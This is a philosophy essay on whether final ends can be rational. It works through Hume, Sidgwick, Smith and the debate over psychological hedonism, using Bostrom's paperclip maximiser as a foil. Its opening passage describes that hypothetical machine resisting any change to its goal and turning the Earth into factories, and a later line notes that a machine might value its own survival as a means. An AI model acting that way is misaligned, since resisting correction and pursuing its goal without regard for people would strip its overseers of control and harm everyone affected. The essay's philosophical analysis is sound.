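# Are Basic Human Motivations Rational? Pleasure, Pain and the Paperclip Maximiser

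## The claim and the senses of "rational" it uses

Practical reason is the capacity to work out what to do, and philosophers disagree about its scope. Most agree that we can use it to criticise how a person pursues what she wants, but it is much less clear whether we can also use it to criticise what she ultimately wants. For example, a woman who rings her dentist might explain that she needs a tooth filled, because otherwise the decay will reach the nerve and hurt. If we then ask why she minds the pain, she will probably think we are joking. Her dislike of pain serves no further purpose of hers, so she can't explain it by naming one.

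Another agent's answers might end at a different point. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) imagined a machine that is far cleverer than any human and whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. This paperclip maximiser would resist any attempt to change its goal and, left to itself, would turn first the Earth and then growing stretches of space into paperclip factories.

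It is tempting to call the woman sensible and the machine mad. One line of argument holds that, so far as reason goes, there is nothing to choose between them. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, supplied its core, and in modern dress it runs as follows:

1. All of a person's motives rest on basic drives. On the hedonist version, these are drives towards pleasure and away from pain.
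2. No basic drive is a truth of logic, and none is knowable a priori, that is, by thought alone and without evidence from experience.
3. Reason does not require anything that is neither a truth of logic nor knowable a priori.
4. Wanting paperclips is likewise neither a truth of logic nor knowable a priori, so reason does not require that either.
5. So wanting paperclips is no less rational than any human appetite.

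*Why are you imagining a smart AI doing such stupid, trivial things?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reaches a similar conclusion. It describes a machine that cares only about making tiny titanium cubes. The machine fully understands happiness but is unmoved by it. On this account, the machine has made no mistake, and the human sense that happiness is valuable without further justification reflects how humans see the world, which other kinds of mind need not share.

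### Final ends and basic drives

A final end is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental end is something it wants because it helps to bring about something else. For the woman with the bad tooth, the appointment is an instrumental end and freedom from pain is a final one. Writers on artificial agents usually call a final end a "final goal" or "terminal value". The same thing can be a final end for one agent and an instrumental end for another. People often value their own survival for its own sake, but Bostrom (2012) pointed out in *The Superintelligent Will* that a machine might value its survival only because surviving would let it do more towards its goal.

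A basic drive is a motivation that does not rest on any further motivation. In *Irrational Desires*, Donald Hubin (1991) gives the example of someone who wants a drink of water. Her desire for the drink is normally basic, while her desire to turn on the tap is not. Hubin added that a desire's history does not affect whether it is basic. Someone who had come to associate taps with cool drinks might end up wanting to turn taps for no further purpose, and that desire would be basic. This matters for premise 1 because hunger also has a history. It evolved because it kept animals alive, but a hungry person does not want a sandwich in order to pass on her genes.

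The hedonist version of premise 1 relies on psychological hedonism, the claim that people are ultimately moved only by their own pleasure and pain. Heathwood (2007) says in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire* that few supporters of this claim think it a necessary truth, and that they generally regard it as a contingent fact about human beings, for psychologists to establish. The argument does not need this claim. If some people want knowledge, or the welfare of their children, for its own sake, the list of basic drives is longer than hedonists suppose, but premises 2 to 4 still apply to it.

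### Five things "rational" can mean

A claim is logically required if denying it leads to a contradiction. Anyone who accepts that all dentists are busy and that Khan is a dentist must accept that Khan is busy. A claim is knowable a priori if thought alone can establish it. Hume's example is that two and three equal half of ten, which we can work out by dividing ten into two equal parts and counting the units in one of them. The two senses are similar, but many philosophers think that some claims meet only the second. For example, we seem able to know without looking that nothing can be red all over and green all over at once, but we can't derive this from the rules of formal logic alone.

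Instrumental rationality is choosing effective means to whatever ends one has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* reports that many philosophers have found it the least controversial norm in the field. It is roughly what Bostrom means by "intelligence" when he argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. He takes no stand on whether the goals themselves are rational.

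Structural rationality is fit among a person's own attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the case of someone who intends to shop for groceries today and believes that to do so she must get on her bike now, yet does not intend to get on her bike. We can tell that her attitudes are incoherent without judging whether the shopping is worth doing. Because failing to intend the means is one kind of incoherence, structural rationality is easy to confuse with instrumental rationality. Hubin's paper shows the difference with an investor who wants only to make as much money as she can and believes that shares in a firm called Megamotors are a good buy, when they are about to crash. If she buys, her end, belief and intention fit together, but the purchase is a terrible means to her end.

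The remaining sense is substantive rationality, which is wanting and doing what there is in fact good reason to want and do. People who say that it is not rational to stake one's life savings on a horse race mean that there are strong reasons against the bet, even if the gambler is coherent. An example from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts, shows the difference between coherence and having good reasons. Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that using a cleaver would be the most violent way, but does not intend to use one. Jo is incoherent, but it does not follow that Jo has a good reason to use a cleaver.

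A person can also be wrong about what reasons they have. In *Rationality and reasons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (2001) describes a guest who falsely believes that his hotel is on fire. It may be rational for him to jump into the canal, because he thinks he has a reason to, although he has none. Parfit therefore concludes that rationality depends on a person's beliefs, while reasons depend on the facts. This distinction matters little for a final end such as freedom from pain, because nearly everyone knows well enough what pain is like.

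Applied to eating when hungry and to the paperclip maximiser, the five senses give these verdicts:

| Sense of "rational" | Eating when hungry | Making paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| Logically required | No. A hungry person who refuses food contradicts nothing. | No. A machine with no interest in paperclips would contradict nothing. |
| Knowable a priori | No. Only experience teaches that hungry people want food. | No. Only the machine's design or behaviour would reveal what it wants. |
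| Instrumentally effective | Yes, if the meal ends the hunger. | Yes, if the factories turn out more paperclips than any alternative would. |
| Structurally coherent | Yes, unless the person also intends to fast before a blood test. | Yes, so long as the machine intends the steps that it believes necessary. |
| Responsive to normative reasons | Most people would say yes. Philosophers disagree about why. | Philosophers disagree. |

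Premise 2 may be less safe than the first two rows make it look. A drive such as hunger is neither true nor false, so it cannot be a truth of logic. At most, someone could know a claim about it a priori. If the claim is that human beings dislike pain, premise 2 is plainly right, since only experience could teach that. But the claim could instead be about reasons, for example that the prospect of pain gives a person a reason to avoid it. A philosopher could accept that no psychological fact is knowable a priori and still hold that this claim is.

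Premise 3 is too strong if it covers beliefs as well as ends. It is irrational to believe in astrology because the evidence is against it, even though the claim that astrology does not work is neither a truth of logic nor knowable a priori. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most epistemologists count ignoring one's evidence as a failure of rationality. A defender can restrict the premise to final ends, on the ground that nothing supports an end in the way that evidence supports a belief. That may be true, but it is the point in dispute, so the restricted premise needs its own argument.

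Some philosophers, including T. M. Scanlon and John Broome, use "rational" only to mean coherent. They accept that people can have better or worse reasons for what they want, but they don't call this a difference in rationality. On their usage, conclusion 5 is true of any coherent paperclip maximiser, but that leaves open whether there is any reason to want paperclips.

### Irrational, or outside reason altogether

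Though unwelcome, a headache is non-rational rather than irrational, because standards of reason don't apply to it. They do apply to beliefs and intentions, because people form and revise these based on what they judge to be true.

It is not obvious which side of this line a basic drive falls on, and the aversion to pain may well fall on both. David Sobel's *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism* (2011) quotes a passage in which Parfit held that people who like or dislike a sensation are neither responding nor failing to respond to reasons. On that view, the dislike that makes a sensation painful is, like the headache, not open to rational assessment. Wanting the pain to stop, or not to return tomorrow, is a further attitude, and Parfit thought that people have reasons for such wants. Two philosophers who disagree about whether "the aversion to pain" is open to rational assessment may therefore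 both be right, if one means the dislike and the other means the want.

"No less rational", in the conclusion, is ambiguous in a related way. In chess, opening with the king's pawn is no less legal than opening with the queen's pawn, because the rules permit both. Humming a waltz is no less legal than humming a march, but only because the rules don't cover humming. If conclusion 5 uses the phrase as in the pawn example, there is a standard of reason for final ends, and both food and paperclips meet it. A defender would then need to say what the standard is and why paperclips meet it. If the humming example is the better match, there is no such standard, so no final end could fail it, not even a wish for one's own agony. Eating when hungry would then be "no less rational" than making paperclips only because neither end can be judged rational or irrational.

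Premises 1 to 4 do not establish the conclusion on either reading. At most they show that reason requires neither the appetite for food nor the appetite for paperclips. Reason also requires neither learning the oboe nor drinking bleach, but it doesn't follow that the two are equally rational. To reach 5, the argument also needs the premise that reason does not forbid any final end.

Hubin defends a premise of roughly that sort. Setting aside desires that are logically impossible to satisfy, he argues that no basic desire can be irrational in a way that stops it from making the acts that serve it at all rational. He allows that a desire may be worth getting rid of because of its effects. For example, wanting to watch the late show every night may be irrational for someone whose late nights interfere with things that matter more to her. But this criticism depends on her other desires, so it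 doesn't apply to a machine that wants only paperclips.

### Where reasons come from

Whether reason forbids any final end depends largely on what makes a consideration a normative reason, meaning one that counts in favour of wanting or doing something. Subjectivism about reasons is the view that all of a person's reasons to act depend on what that person wants, or would want under suitable conditions, such as being well informed. Sobel (2005), in *Pain for Objectivists*, states the view in terms of "contingent concerns", which a person could have or lack and still be a coherent agent. Objectivism about reasons is the view that some reasons hold whatever the person wants. Weak objectivists accept that wants ground some reasons, such as a reason to choose chocolate ice cream over strawberry, but hold that other reasons do not depend on wants. Strong objectivists hold that wants ground no reasons,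 or almost none, so they have to explain the ice cream choice in another way, for instance by the enjoyment it gives. Parfit, who rejected subjectivism, called the two views "desire-based" and "value-based", and thought the desire-based view was more widely accepted. Heathwood lists Richard Brandt, Bernard Williams, Michael Smith and Mark Schroeder among its defenders, and Warren Quinn, Jonathan Dancy and Parfit among its opponents.

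For a subjectivist, the hungry person has a reason to eat because she wants food or relief from hunger, and a paperclip maximiser, if it has wants in the relevant sense, has a reason to make paperclips on the same kind of basis. A subjectivist who appeals to what an agent would want after ideal reflection can add that reflection might or might not change what the machine wants. An objectivist can say that pain gives its sufferer a reason to escape it, while paperclips give nobody a reason to make them. Objectivism alone does not establish this, since it leaves open which things are worth wanting, so the objectivist still has to argue for the claim about pain.

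## Hume's argument that reason cannot justify an ultimate end

Hume thought that no argument could justify avoiding pain, or anything else that people want for its own sake. He argued for this view in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), starting from what people can do with reason, and again in *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), starting from what happens when someone keeps asking why. He called a final end an "ultimate end", and he used "passions" to mean both emotions and desires.

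### Why reasoning alone moves nobody

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume argued that reason alone cannot move anyone to act, and so cannot hold back a passion either. He concluded that reason and passion never compete, contrary to moralists since the ancient Greeks, who had described virtue as the victory of reason over passion.

Hume began by distinguishing two kinds of reasoning. People compare ideas, as in arithmetic, or use experience to discover matters of fact, above all what causes what. A merchant who adds up his accounts is comparing ideas, but he does it to learn what payment will settle a debt, so the arithmetic affects what he does through a belief about causes. Beliefs about causes affect what people do only if they care about the cause or the effect. Someone who learns that clove oil numbs a sore tooth will look for clove oil if she has a sore tooth and minds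 it, but the discovery wouldn't affect what she does if she cared about neither the oil nor the tooth.

Hume then argued that only a contrary impulse can check an impulse. Since reasoning produces no impulses of its own, it can't resist any. This is the context of his remark that reason is "the slave of the passions".

People do seem to feel a contest between reason and passion, though. A patient who dreads the dentist's drill may make herself keep the appointment, and she would probably say that her reason had won. Hume thought that some desires, such as the love of life or a general appetite for what is good, are so calm that people mistake them for reasoning. On his account, the patient's calm desire for healthy teeth has outweighed a violent fear. Mattey's *Notes on Hume's Treatise* quotes a similar case from Hume's later dissertation on the passions, in which a man works hard "from reason;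 that is, from a calm desire of riches".

The argument depends heavily on Hume's list of only two uses of reason. Someone who thinks we can see, on reflection, that agony is worth avoiding believes in a use he left out. She may add that seeing this moves people. Hume would challenge her to say what they see. But even if he is right that reasoning never moves anyone, it might still be able to assess what does. Similarly, an auditor may be able to establish that a firm owes debts without having the power to make it pay them.

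### Why a passion cannot be false

Hume's second argument in the same chapter bears more directly on whether passions can be assessed as rational. He calls a passion "an original existence", meaning that it does not copy anything else. An idea of the dentist's street, by contrast, represents the street and may misrepresent it. Hume thought that being contrary to truth or reason just means being a copy that disagrees with its original. Anger, like being thirsty or over five feet tall, copies nothing, so it can't be contrary to truth or reason.

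He allowed two senses in which people may loosely call a passion unreasonable. It may rest on a belief in something that does not exist, as when a child fears a ghost. Or it may lead someone to choose means that will not achieve the end. In both cases, he added, the fault lies strictly in the judgment, and the passion usually goes when the judgment does. A man who longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious stops longing for it once he learns that it isn't. (The philosopher Christine Korsgaard objects that even reasoning about means needs a norm requiring people to take them.)

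When a passion involves neither kind of mistake, Hume said, "the understanding can neither justify nor condemn" it. He wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger, to choose one's own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest unease, or to prefer what one admits is one's own lesser good to one's greater. People with these preferences need not be wrong about the facts. Someone who prefers the world's destruction to a scratch may know exactly how many people live in the world and how little a scratch hurts.

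Hume says that if reason cannot condemn a man for preferring the destruction of the world to the scratching of his finger, it cannot justify the ordinary preference either, so this does not defend the man's preference. In Hume's view, reason has no rules about final ends, just as chess has no rules about humming. He therefore supplies the premise that the modern argument lacks, that reason does not forbid any final end.

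### Where the questions run out

The appendix on moral sentiment in the *Enquiry* contains Hume's best-known argument about ends. Ask a man why he exercises, Hume wrote, and he will say that he wants to keep his health. Ask why he wants health, and he will say that sickness is painful. Ask why he hates pain, and he can give no reason at all. The man might instead say that he needs health for his work, that he works for money, and that money buys pleasure, but there too it would be absurd to ask for anything further. The reasoning has five steps:

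1. When a person wants something only as a means, she wants it because of something else that it leads to.
2. If she were indifferent to that other thing, she would be indifferent to the means.
3. The series cannot go on for ever.
4. So she wants at least one thing on its own account.
5. She wants it because it agrees immediately with human sentiment, and reason plays no part.

Hume asserts step 3 without much argument, but step 2, which he states earlier in the appendix, supports it. In an endless series, a person's interest in each item would depend on her interest in the next, and her interest would have no source. A circular series has the same problem. Suppose a man exercises to stay healthy, stays healthy to earn money, and earns money to pay for his gym. If he cared about nothing else, it would be hard to see why he cared about any of these things.

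Step 4 does not show that every series ends in the same place. Hume's two lines of questioning end at pain and pleasure, but in his next paragraph he treats virtue as another thing that people find desirable on its own account.

Hume describes further points where justification stops in the *Treatise*. In *Of the direct passions*, he says that most passions arise from pleasure and pain, but that some come from an instinct that is "perfectly unaccountable". He lists hunger, lust, a few other bodily appetites, the desire to see our enemies punished and the desire for our friends' happiness. These passions produce pleasure and pain rather than arising from them, so Hume was not a psychological hedonist. On this view, hunger makes a meal pleasant, rather than arising from the thought of how pleasant the meal would be. He traces even our general tendency to seek good and avoid evil to an "original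 instinct" of the mind.

"Unaccountable" now sounds too strong, since biologists can explain much of why animals get hungry. But the evolutionary history of hunger does not give the hungry person a further end or show that food is worth wanting. If Hume meant that nobody can justify the appetite by pointing to a deeper one, these biological explanations do not refute him.

### What could be a priori

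Premise 2 of the modern argument is secure when applied to a drive itself or to the claim that people have that drive, but less secure when applied to the claim that what the drive aims at is worth pursuing. Hume's arguments apply differently to the drive and to each of these two claims.

Premise 2 is trivially true of drives, because it is true of any state of mind. A child's state of believing that seven is a prime number isn't a truth of mathematics, although what the child believes is one, and we don't conclude that arithmetic lies outside reason. To get a more interesting result, Hume has to show that a drive involves nothing that could be correct or mistaken, in the way that what the child believes could be. He tries to show this with his argument about original existences.

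Hume would agree that only experience could teach us that human beings dislike pain. He traced our sentiments to "the internal frame and constitution of animals", which might have been different. We can use reason to discover what people want, just as we can use it to discover that copper conducts electricity, but the discovery does not commit us to wanting the same thing.

Some contingent facts may be knowable a priori, which complicates the argument. The philosopher Michael Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, holds that a person can know by reflection alone that she exists and is an agent. She wonders whether reflection can teach her anything, tries it, and finds that it has. If Smith is right, she can know without observation that she wants something, since she wanted to know whether reflection could teach her anything. But she would not learn from this whether human beings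 want food, so it does not undermine premise 2 on that point.

The remaining proposition is that an end such as freedom from pain is worth pursuing. The argument about original existences does not apply to it, because a proposition can be true or false even if passions cannot. Hume needs another argument, and the *Enquiry* has one, though he aimed it at morality. He asks what fact the crime of ingratitude consists in. We find ill will or indifference, but these are not always crimes. Hume denies that the crime lies in the relation of contrast between one person's kindness and the other's unkindness, because the same contrast appears when a man returns good for evil, and we praise him for it. A sapling that outgrows and kills its parent tree stands in the same relations to it as Nero did to the mother he murdered. Hume concludes that blame comes from the observer's sentiments. He compares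 it to the beauty of a circle, which is not among the properties that Euclid describes.

The sapling is a weak example. It doesn't know what it is doing, and anyone who thinks wrongness is a relation can include the killer's knowledge in it. Hume's demand that his opponents specify the relation is harder to meet. An objectivist can answer that the relation is counting in favour, as when the fact that something hurts counts in favour of wanting it to stop. Hume would probably say he did not understand this, and the objectivist can't define it for him in terms he already accepts.

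The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, thought that we do understand such claims and can know some of them a priori. He held that two principles are as self-evident as the axiom that adding equals to equals gives equals: one ought not to prefer a present lesser good to a future greater good, and one ought not to prefer one's own lesser good to the greater good of another. These principles conflict with Hume's examples. The man who would let the world end to save his finger from a scratch breaks the second principle, because he prefers his own lesser good to the greater good of everybody else. The man who knowingly prefers his own lesser good to his greater breaks the first, the principle of prudence, at least when the lesser good comes sooner. Parfit, more than a century later, also held that we know fundamental truths about reasons by thinking and not by observation.

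If Sidgwick was right, some claims about what to pursue are a priori, and premise 2 fails for them. But these two axioms concern how to weigh goods against each other and, as Sidgwick recognised, do not settle what is good. He warned that "one ought to aim at one's own good" is close to a tautology, since we may define "good" as what one ought to aim at. He also thought that his axiom about present and future had no logical connection with the claim that pleasure is the sole ultimate good. Someone could therefore accept the axioms and still ask whether pain is bad.

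Raw human self-concern falls short of Sidgwick's axioms, as the paperclip machine does. A machine that turned everyone into paperclips would plainly ignore the good of others. A person who dreaded only her own pain, and today's pain more than next year's, would also fail to meet the axioms, and many human appetites are closer to that than to impartial concern.

### Desires are about something

Hume wrote that an angry man's passion no more refers to another object than his height does. But wanting a drink seems to differ from wanting a sandwich because the two desires are about different things. Qu's *The Simple Duality* collects Hume scholars' verdicts on the passage, which Annette Baier called "one very silly paragraph" and Robert Fogelin called a "disaster". The passage is also hard to reconcile with the rest of Hume's theory, in which pride is always directed at oneself and a man may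 fear for the life of a sick friend. Hume seems to have left the paragraph out when he reworked the chapter for his later dissertation, since it has no counterpart among the parallels that Mattey lists.

Qu responds by distinguishing being about something from representing it. For Hume, to represent a thing is to copy it, which requires resembling it and deriving from it. Anger at John is directed at John without being a copy of him. Since Hume's argument needs only the claim that passions are not copies, Qu thinks it can still work even if passions have objects. *The Myth of Original Existence* likewise points out that Hume never says that passions contain no ideas.

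This defends the text, but if Hume showed only that desires are not copies, they might still be correct or incorrect in some other way. Modern Humeans have therefore looked for a better account of how desires differ from beliefs, and most have appealed to "direction of fit". The idea goes back to an example by the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man comes home without the butter on his list, he has made a mistake in his shopping. If he bought margarine and the detective wrote "butter", the record is wrong. Beliefs are like the record because they are supposed to fit the world, while desires are like the list because people try to make the world fit them.

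In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith tried to put this without metaphor. Roughly, a person's belief that the road is dry tends to disappear when she has a perception that the road is not dry, whereas a desire that the road be dry tends to persist and disposes her to make it dry. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, object that this misclassifies some beliefs and desires. A driver on a hot day sees what look like puddles ahead, recognises the illusion, and goes on believing that the road is dry. A fair-weather football fan wants her team to win only until it starts losing, so her desire disappears as a belief is supposed to. Smith could answer the puddle example by requiring that the driver believe what she seems to see, but then he would be using belief to explain what belief is.

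Some philosophers prefer a normative version. *Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012), for example, argues that we should understand the idea in terms of how beliefs and desires ought to behave. Sobel and Copp think that such versions face much the same problems. But Hume's defenders need only the claim that a desire is not at fault merely because the world fails to match it, not a definition of desire. Sobel and Copp themselves accept that desires cannot be true.

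That claim is plausible, but it is weaker than Hume's. A shopping list isn't wrong just because the bag is empty, but it may be wrong in other ways, such as including almonds for a guest with a nut allergy. A Humean can fairly say that almonds are a bad means to the host's end of feeding the guest. The question is whether an end that serves no further end can also be wrong. Smith cites the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's suggestion that it can, because a desire for something for its own sake is correct if the thing is desirable and incorrect if it isn't. On that view, we can assess desires even though they aren't true or false. We would still have to settle whether anything is desirable in the relevant sense, which returns us to the proposition about worth that the argument about original existences didn't address.

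### Stopping at something that justifies itself

The regress argument has a gap between steps 4 and 5. Even if the man's answers must stop at pain, they may stop there either because no reason supports his aversion or because he has already given the reason, namely what pain is like. A geometry student asked to justify each line of a proof will also eventually run out of earlier lines to cite. Many philosophers think that some of her starting points need no support from anything else, and Sidgwick thought the same of his axioms.

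In his story about exercise, Hume asks what a man wants and why he wants it. The man eventually has no further desire to mention, but it does not follow that nothing counts in favour of the desire he has, unless only another desire could count in its favour. Subjectivists about reasons may believe something close to that, but Hume's story does not establish it.

A Humean has two good answers. First, if people may say that their aversion to pain justifies itself, a paperclip maximiser can seemingly say the same about paperclips. Self-justification helps the objectivist only if we can tell which ends have it. Second, if the test is whether a principle seems evident on calm reflection, Hume can explain why it seems so, because he expected people to mistake calm desires for the work of reason. Sidgwick's certainty about the greater good may just be a calm appetite for good.

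Sidgwick had considered the origins of moral beliefs, and he replied that no theory about their causes had shown that those causes tended to make his axioms false. This seems fair up to a point. Hume's diagnosis shows how someone could mistake a feeling for an insight, but not that Sidgwick did so, and people are also calm when they accept that two and two make four. Arithmetic, however, has proofs and wide agreement behind it. Hume had plainly thought about preferring a lesser good to a greater one, and he did not find it evident that we should prefer the greater.

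### Not required, but still open to criticism

Even if reason does not require any final end, it may still count against some. Hume denied this because he thought that only something that can be false can be contrary to reason. But in his own account of fear, he describes people who tremble at the edge of a precipice although they know they are perfectly safe. They have no false belief and have chosen no bad means, so by his test their fear is not contrary to reason. Most people would call it irrational, because fear is a response to danger and these people know there isn't any.

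Hume could reply that this criticism is loose talk, and that the trembler is imagining more danger than he believes there is. Or he could accept the criticism of fear but deny that it extends to final ends. Danger makes fear fitting, but it is much less obvious what would make it fitting to want something for its own sake. I expect most Humeans would give the second reply.

Anyone who gives that answer abandons the general claim that only things with a truth value are open to rational criticism, and must then argue separately that final ends are a special case.

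In *Humean Rationality* (2005), Smith suggests that Hume demanded so much of reason because he took deduction as his model. When someone believes the premises of a valid argument and comes to believe its conclusion, her change of mind mirrors the steps of the argument. This isn't so when she infers from past experience that aspirin will ease tomorrow's headache, or when she forms a new desire, and Hume was sceptical about reason in both cases. Most people who accept the argument about paperclips would not give up the inference about aspirin, so they can't rely on the deductive standard alone to show that reason cannot justify desires. But rejecting that standard does not provide another, and Smith leaves open whether coherence among a person's attitudes could justify a desire to act morally.

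In *The Moral Problem*, Smith tried to find a standard himself. He accepted that desires are neither true nor false, but argued that people whose desires were immune to reasoned criticism would all end up wanting the same things for their own sake. He now thinks this argument failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, one utilitarian and one not, who each study the other's premises and find grounds to reject them. To say which of them is reasoning ideally, we would already have to know what is desirable, which is what the argument was meant to establish.

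Smith's newer argument starts from what it is to be an agent. He says we can rank agents by how well they exercise the capacities that make them agents, such as knowing the world and satisfying their desires in it, just as we can rank parasites by how well they live off their hosts. He believes this standard leads to moral requirements on every possible agent capable of reflection, which would include a reflective paperclip maximiser. But a parasite makes no mistake by being bad at living off its host, and a machine might likewise accept that it ranks low as an agent and see no reason to change. Smith can answer that agents, unlike parasites, can ask what they have reason to do, and that only an agent can ask this. He would still need a further argument to show that the machine has a reason to want anything other than paperclips.

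## Whether people pursue only pleasure and avoid only pain

The man in Hume's example could give no reason for hating pain. Psychological hedonists think that everyone's reasons, if we knew our own minds, would end at either pain or pleasure. Hume disagreed, because he thought that hunger, revenge and friendship have aims other than gaining pleasure or avoiding pain. The answer affects how many basic drives premise 1 has to cover. Psychologists have tried to settle the question by experiment.

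### What psychological hedonists claim

Tilley (2012), in *Hedonism*, defines psychological hedonism as the claim that whenever people act on purpose, they ultimately do so out of a desire for their own pleasure, which includes the absence of pain. A father who sits up all night with a feverish child does not immediately refute this claim. A hedonist can agree that he wants the fever to fall, that he is helping the child, and that he has never thought about his own pleasure. She only has to add that he wants the fever to fall because of how he will feel, whether or not he realises it.

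Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, wrote in 1789 that nature had put mankind under "two sovereign masters, pain, and pleasure", and that these determine what we do. Weakness of will is a problem for this claim because it covers actions as well as desires. Someone may dread toothache more than anything and still not ring the dentist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* therefore concentrates on the more modest claim that only pleasure and pain motivate us. That claim also allows for mistakes, since a woman who steps under a scalding shower is still pursuing pleasure if she expects the water to be warm.

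People have defended several other views under the same name. In *Butler's Stone*, Tilley (2018) distinguishes reductive hedonism, on which every desire is a desire for pleasure, from intrinsic hedonism, on which people do want other things, but only as means to pleasure or sources of it. For a reductive hedonist, wanting a sandwich just is wanting the pleasure of eating it. Genetic hedonism is the view that each of our present desires grew out of a desire for pleasure. A genetic hedonist can accept that a miser now wants money for its own sake, provided he first wanted it for the pleasures it would buy.

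A cautious hedonist might say only that the desire for pleasure usually outweighs other desires. The philosopher Gregory Kavka discussed a similar view about self-interest, which he called "predominant egoism". It allows exceptions when a person has little at stake or when much else is at stake. The cautious view is much easier to believe than Tilley's definition, but a hedonist who adopts it concedes that people have other basic drives.

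Most hedonists present their theory as a discovery about human beings. Some people instead treat it as true by definition, because they take "being motivated" to mean aiming at the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The phrase doesn't mean that in ordinary English, and redefining it wouldn't settle whether people are ever moved by anything except the prospect of pleasure.

### Why people have believed it

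The ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus and his followers drew evidence from the behavior of infants. In Cicero's *On Ends*, an Epicurean argues that every animal seeks pleasure and avoids pain as soon as it is born, before anything has corrupted its judgment. The Stoics, a rival school, replied that a newborn animal's first impulse is to preserve itself. The Roman Stoic Seneca described a baby learning to stand, who falls, cries, and gets up again, although staying on the floor would hurt less. He added that a tortoise on its back is in no pain but struggles until it is the right way up.

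A hedonist could say that the baby expects to enjoy standing, but it is hard to believe that a baby has that much foresight. The Epicurean observation also supports less than the Epicureans wanted. Infants turn towards milk and away from pinpricks, which is good evidence that pleasure and pain motivate them, but not that nothing else does. And even if we knew everything that motivates a newborn, we could not infer from it what motivates an adult.

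The argument from simplicity is more popular today. We can describe any action as a pursuit of pleasure, and a theory with one basic motive is simpler than a theory with ten. But the same reasoning would support many rival theories, because with some ingenuity we could also explain everything people do by a desire for survival alone, or for self-improvement alone. Simplicity helps us choose between theories that fit the evidence equally well, so the hedonist first needs to show that her theory fits the evidence.

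Many people also argue that every action is selfish because it comes from the agent's own desire. Tilley replies that a desire can be mine without being about me. If I want my enemy to suffer, the desire is mine, but it is about his suffering.

Tilley also rejects the common argument that pleasure must be our goal because we always get some from doing what we set out to do. Tilley denies that we always get pleasure this way, because satisfying a desire is different from satisfying the person who has it. A man who wants to die by electrocution may get what he wants, but he won't enjoy having got it. And even if pleasure did follow every successful action, it might be a by-product. Tilley's example is James, whose mother lectures him about church and toothbrushing whenever he goes home, though he doesn't go home for the lecture.

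### Butler's stone

Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century English bishop, made the most famous argument against psychological hedonism. In the eleventh of his *Fifteen Sermons*, he claimed that our appetites aim at "external things themselves" and not at the pleasure that comes from them. He argued that without an appetite for food, we would enjoy eating it no more than swallowing a stone. On his view, the pleasure depends on the appetite, so the appetite can't be a desire for the pleasure.

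Many pleasures do seem to depend on a prior desire. The result of a football match, for example, delights only people who wanted one side to win. But a cool breeze can be pleasant to someone who had not wanted one. Tilley therefore gives Butler the more modest premise that some things please us only because we already wanted them.

The philosopher Elliott Sober objects that Butler's conclusion still doesn't follow. Intrinsic hedonists believe that people want food because they expect it to bring pleasure. Butler shows at most that the pleasure comes after the desire, but the expectation of pleasure could come before it. A woman might expect to enjoy lunch, want it for that reason, eat it, and then enjoy it.

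Henry Home, Lord Kames, a Scottish judge and philosopher of Butler's time, tried to close this gap. He reasoned that if a kind act will gratify me only if I want to do it, I can't expect the gratification until I already have the desire. Tilley rejects this too, and it does seem to confuse what is needed to feel a pleasure with what is needed to expect it. A man who cares nothing for his neighbours might hear that volunteers are happy, sign up at a soup kitchen for that reason, and start to care about the people he meets there. He would have expected the pleasure before he had the desire it depended on.

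Butler does better against reductive hedonism. If wanting a sandwich just is wanting pleasure, the hedonist has to say where the pleasure comes from, and in many cases the natural answer mentions a desire for something other than pleasure. *Butler's Stone and Ultimate Psychological Hedonism* therefore credits Butler with refuting the reductive theory, but not the theory that pleasure is our only ultimate aim. Tilley, however, thinks a committed reductive hedonist would not grant Butler's premise. He uses the argument instead to block an inference that leads many people to intrinsic hedonism. They notice that pleasure reliably follows when people get what they want, and infer that people wanted the pleasure all along. Butler's alternative explanation is that we are often pleased because we got what we wanted.

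The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore drew a related distinction in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). When he thinks of a glass of port, the thought may be pleasant, and the pleasantness may help to make him want the port. But a thought can be pleasant without being about pleasure, so pleasure may help cause his desire even though what he wants is the port.

### Whether anything could count against it

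Critics of hedonism usually rely on examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions a soldier who chooses a painful death to save her comrades, a walker who kicks a stone "just for the hell of it", and a dying person who clings to life while fully expecting more pain than pleasure. Hedonists reply that the soldier may expect a joyful afterlife, or half a second of pride, and that the dying person may secretly believe some pleasure is still to come.

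More generally, hedonists can reply that such desires are not basic. On their view, the soldier does want her comrades to live, but only because she thinks their survival would bring her pleasure or spare her pain. Hedonists can say the same about the desire for food, fame, knowledge or revenge, so they can accept everything Butler said about the objects of these desires.

The problem with this response is that it fits any choice a person could make. Suppose a wrestler has to choose between a training session that will hurt her knees and an evening at home with a plate of linguine. Hedonists can say she wanted the linguine if she stays in, and that she wanted to feel proud or avoid feeling lazy if she goes. The philosopher Karl Popper complained that psychoanalysts could explain any behaviour in this way, and that a theory compatible with everything that might happen can't be used to predict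 what will happen. If hedonists instead make definite predictions, the soldier and many others look like straightforward counterexamples.

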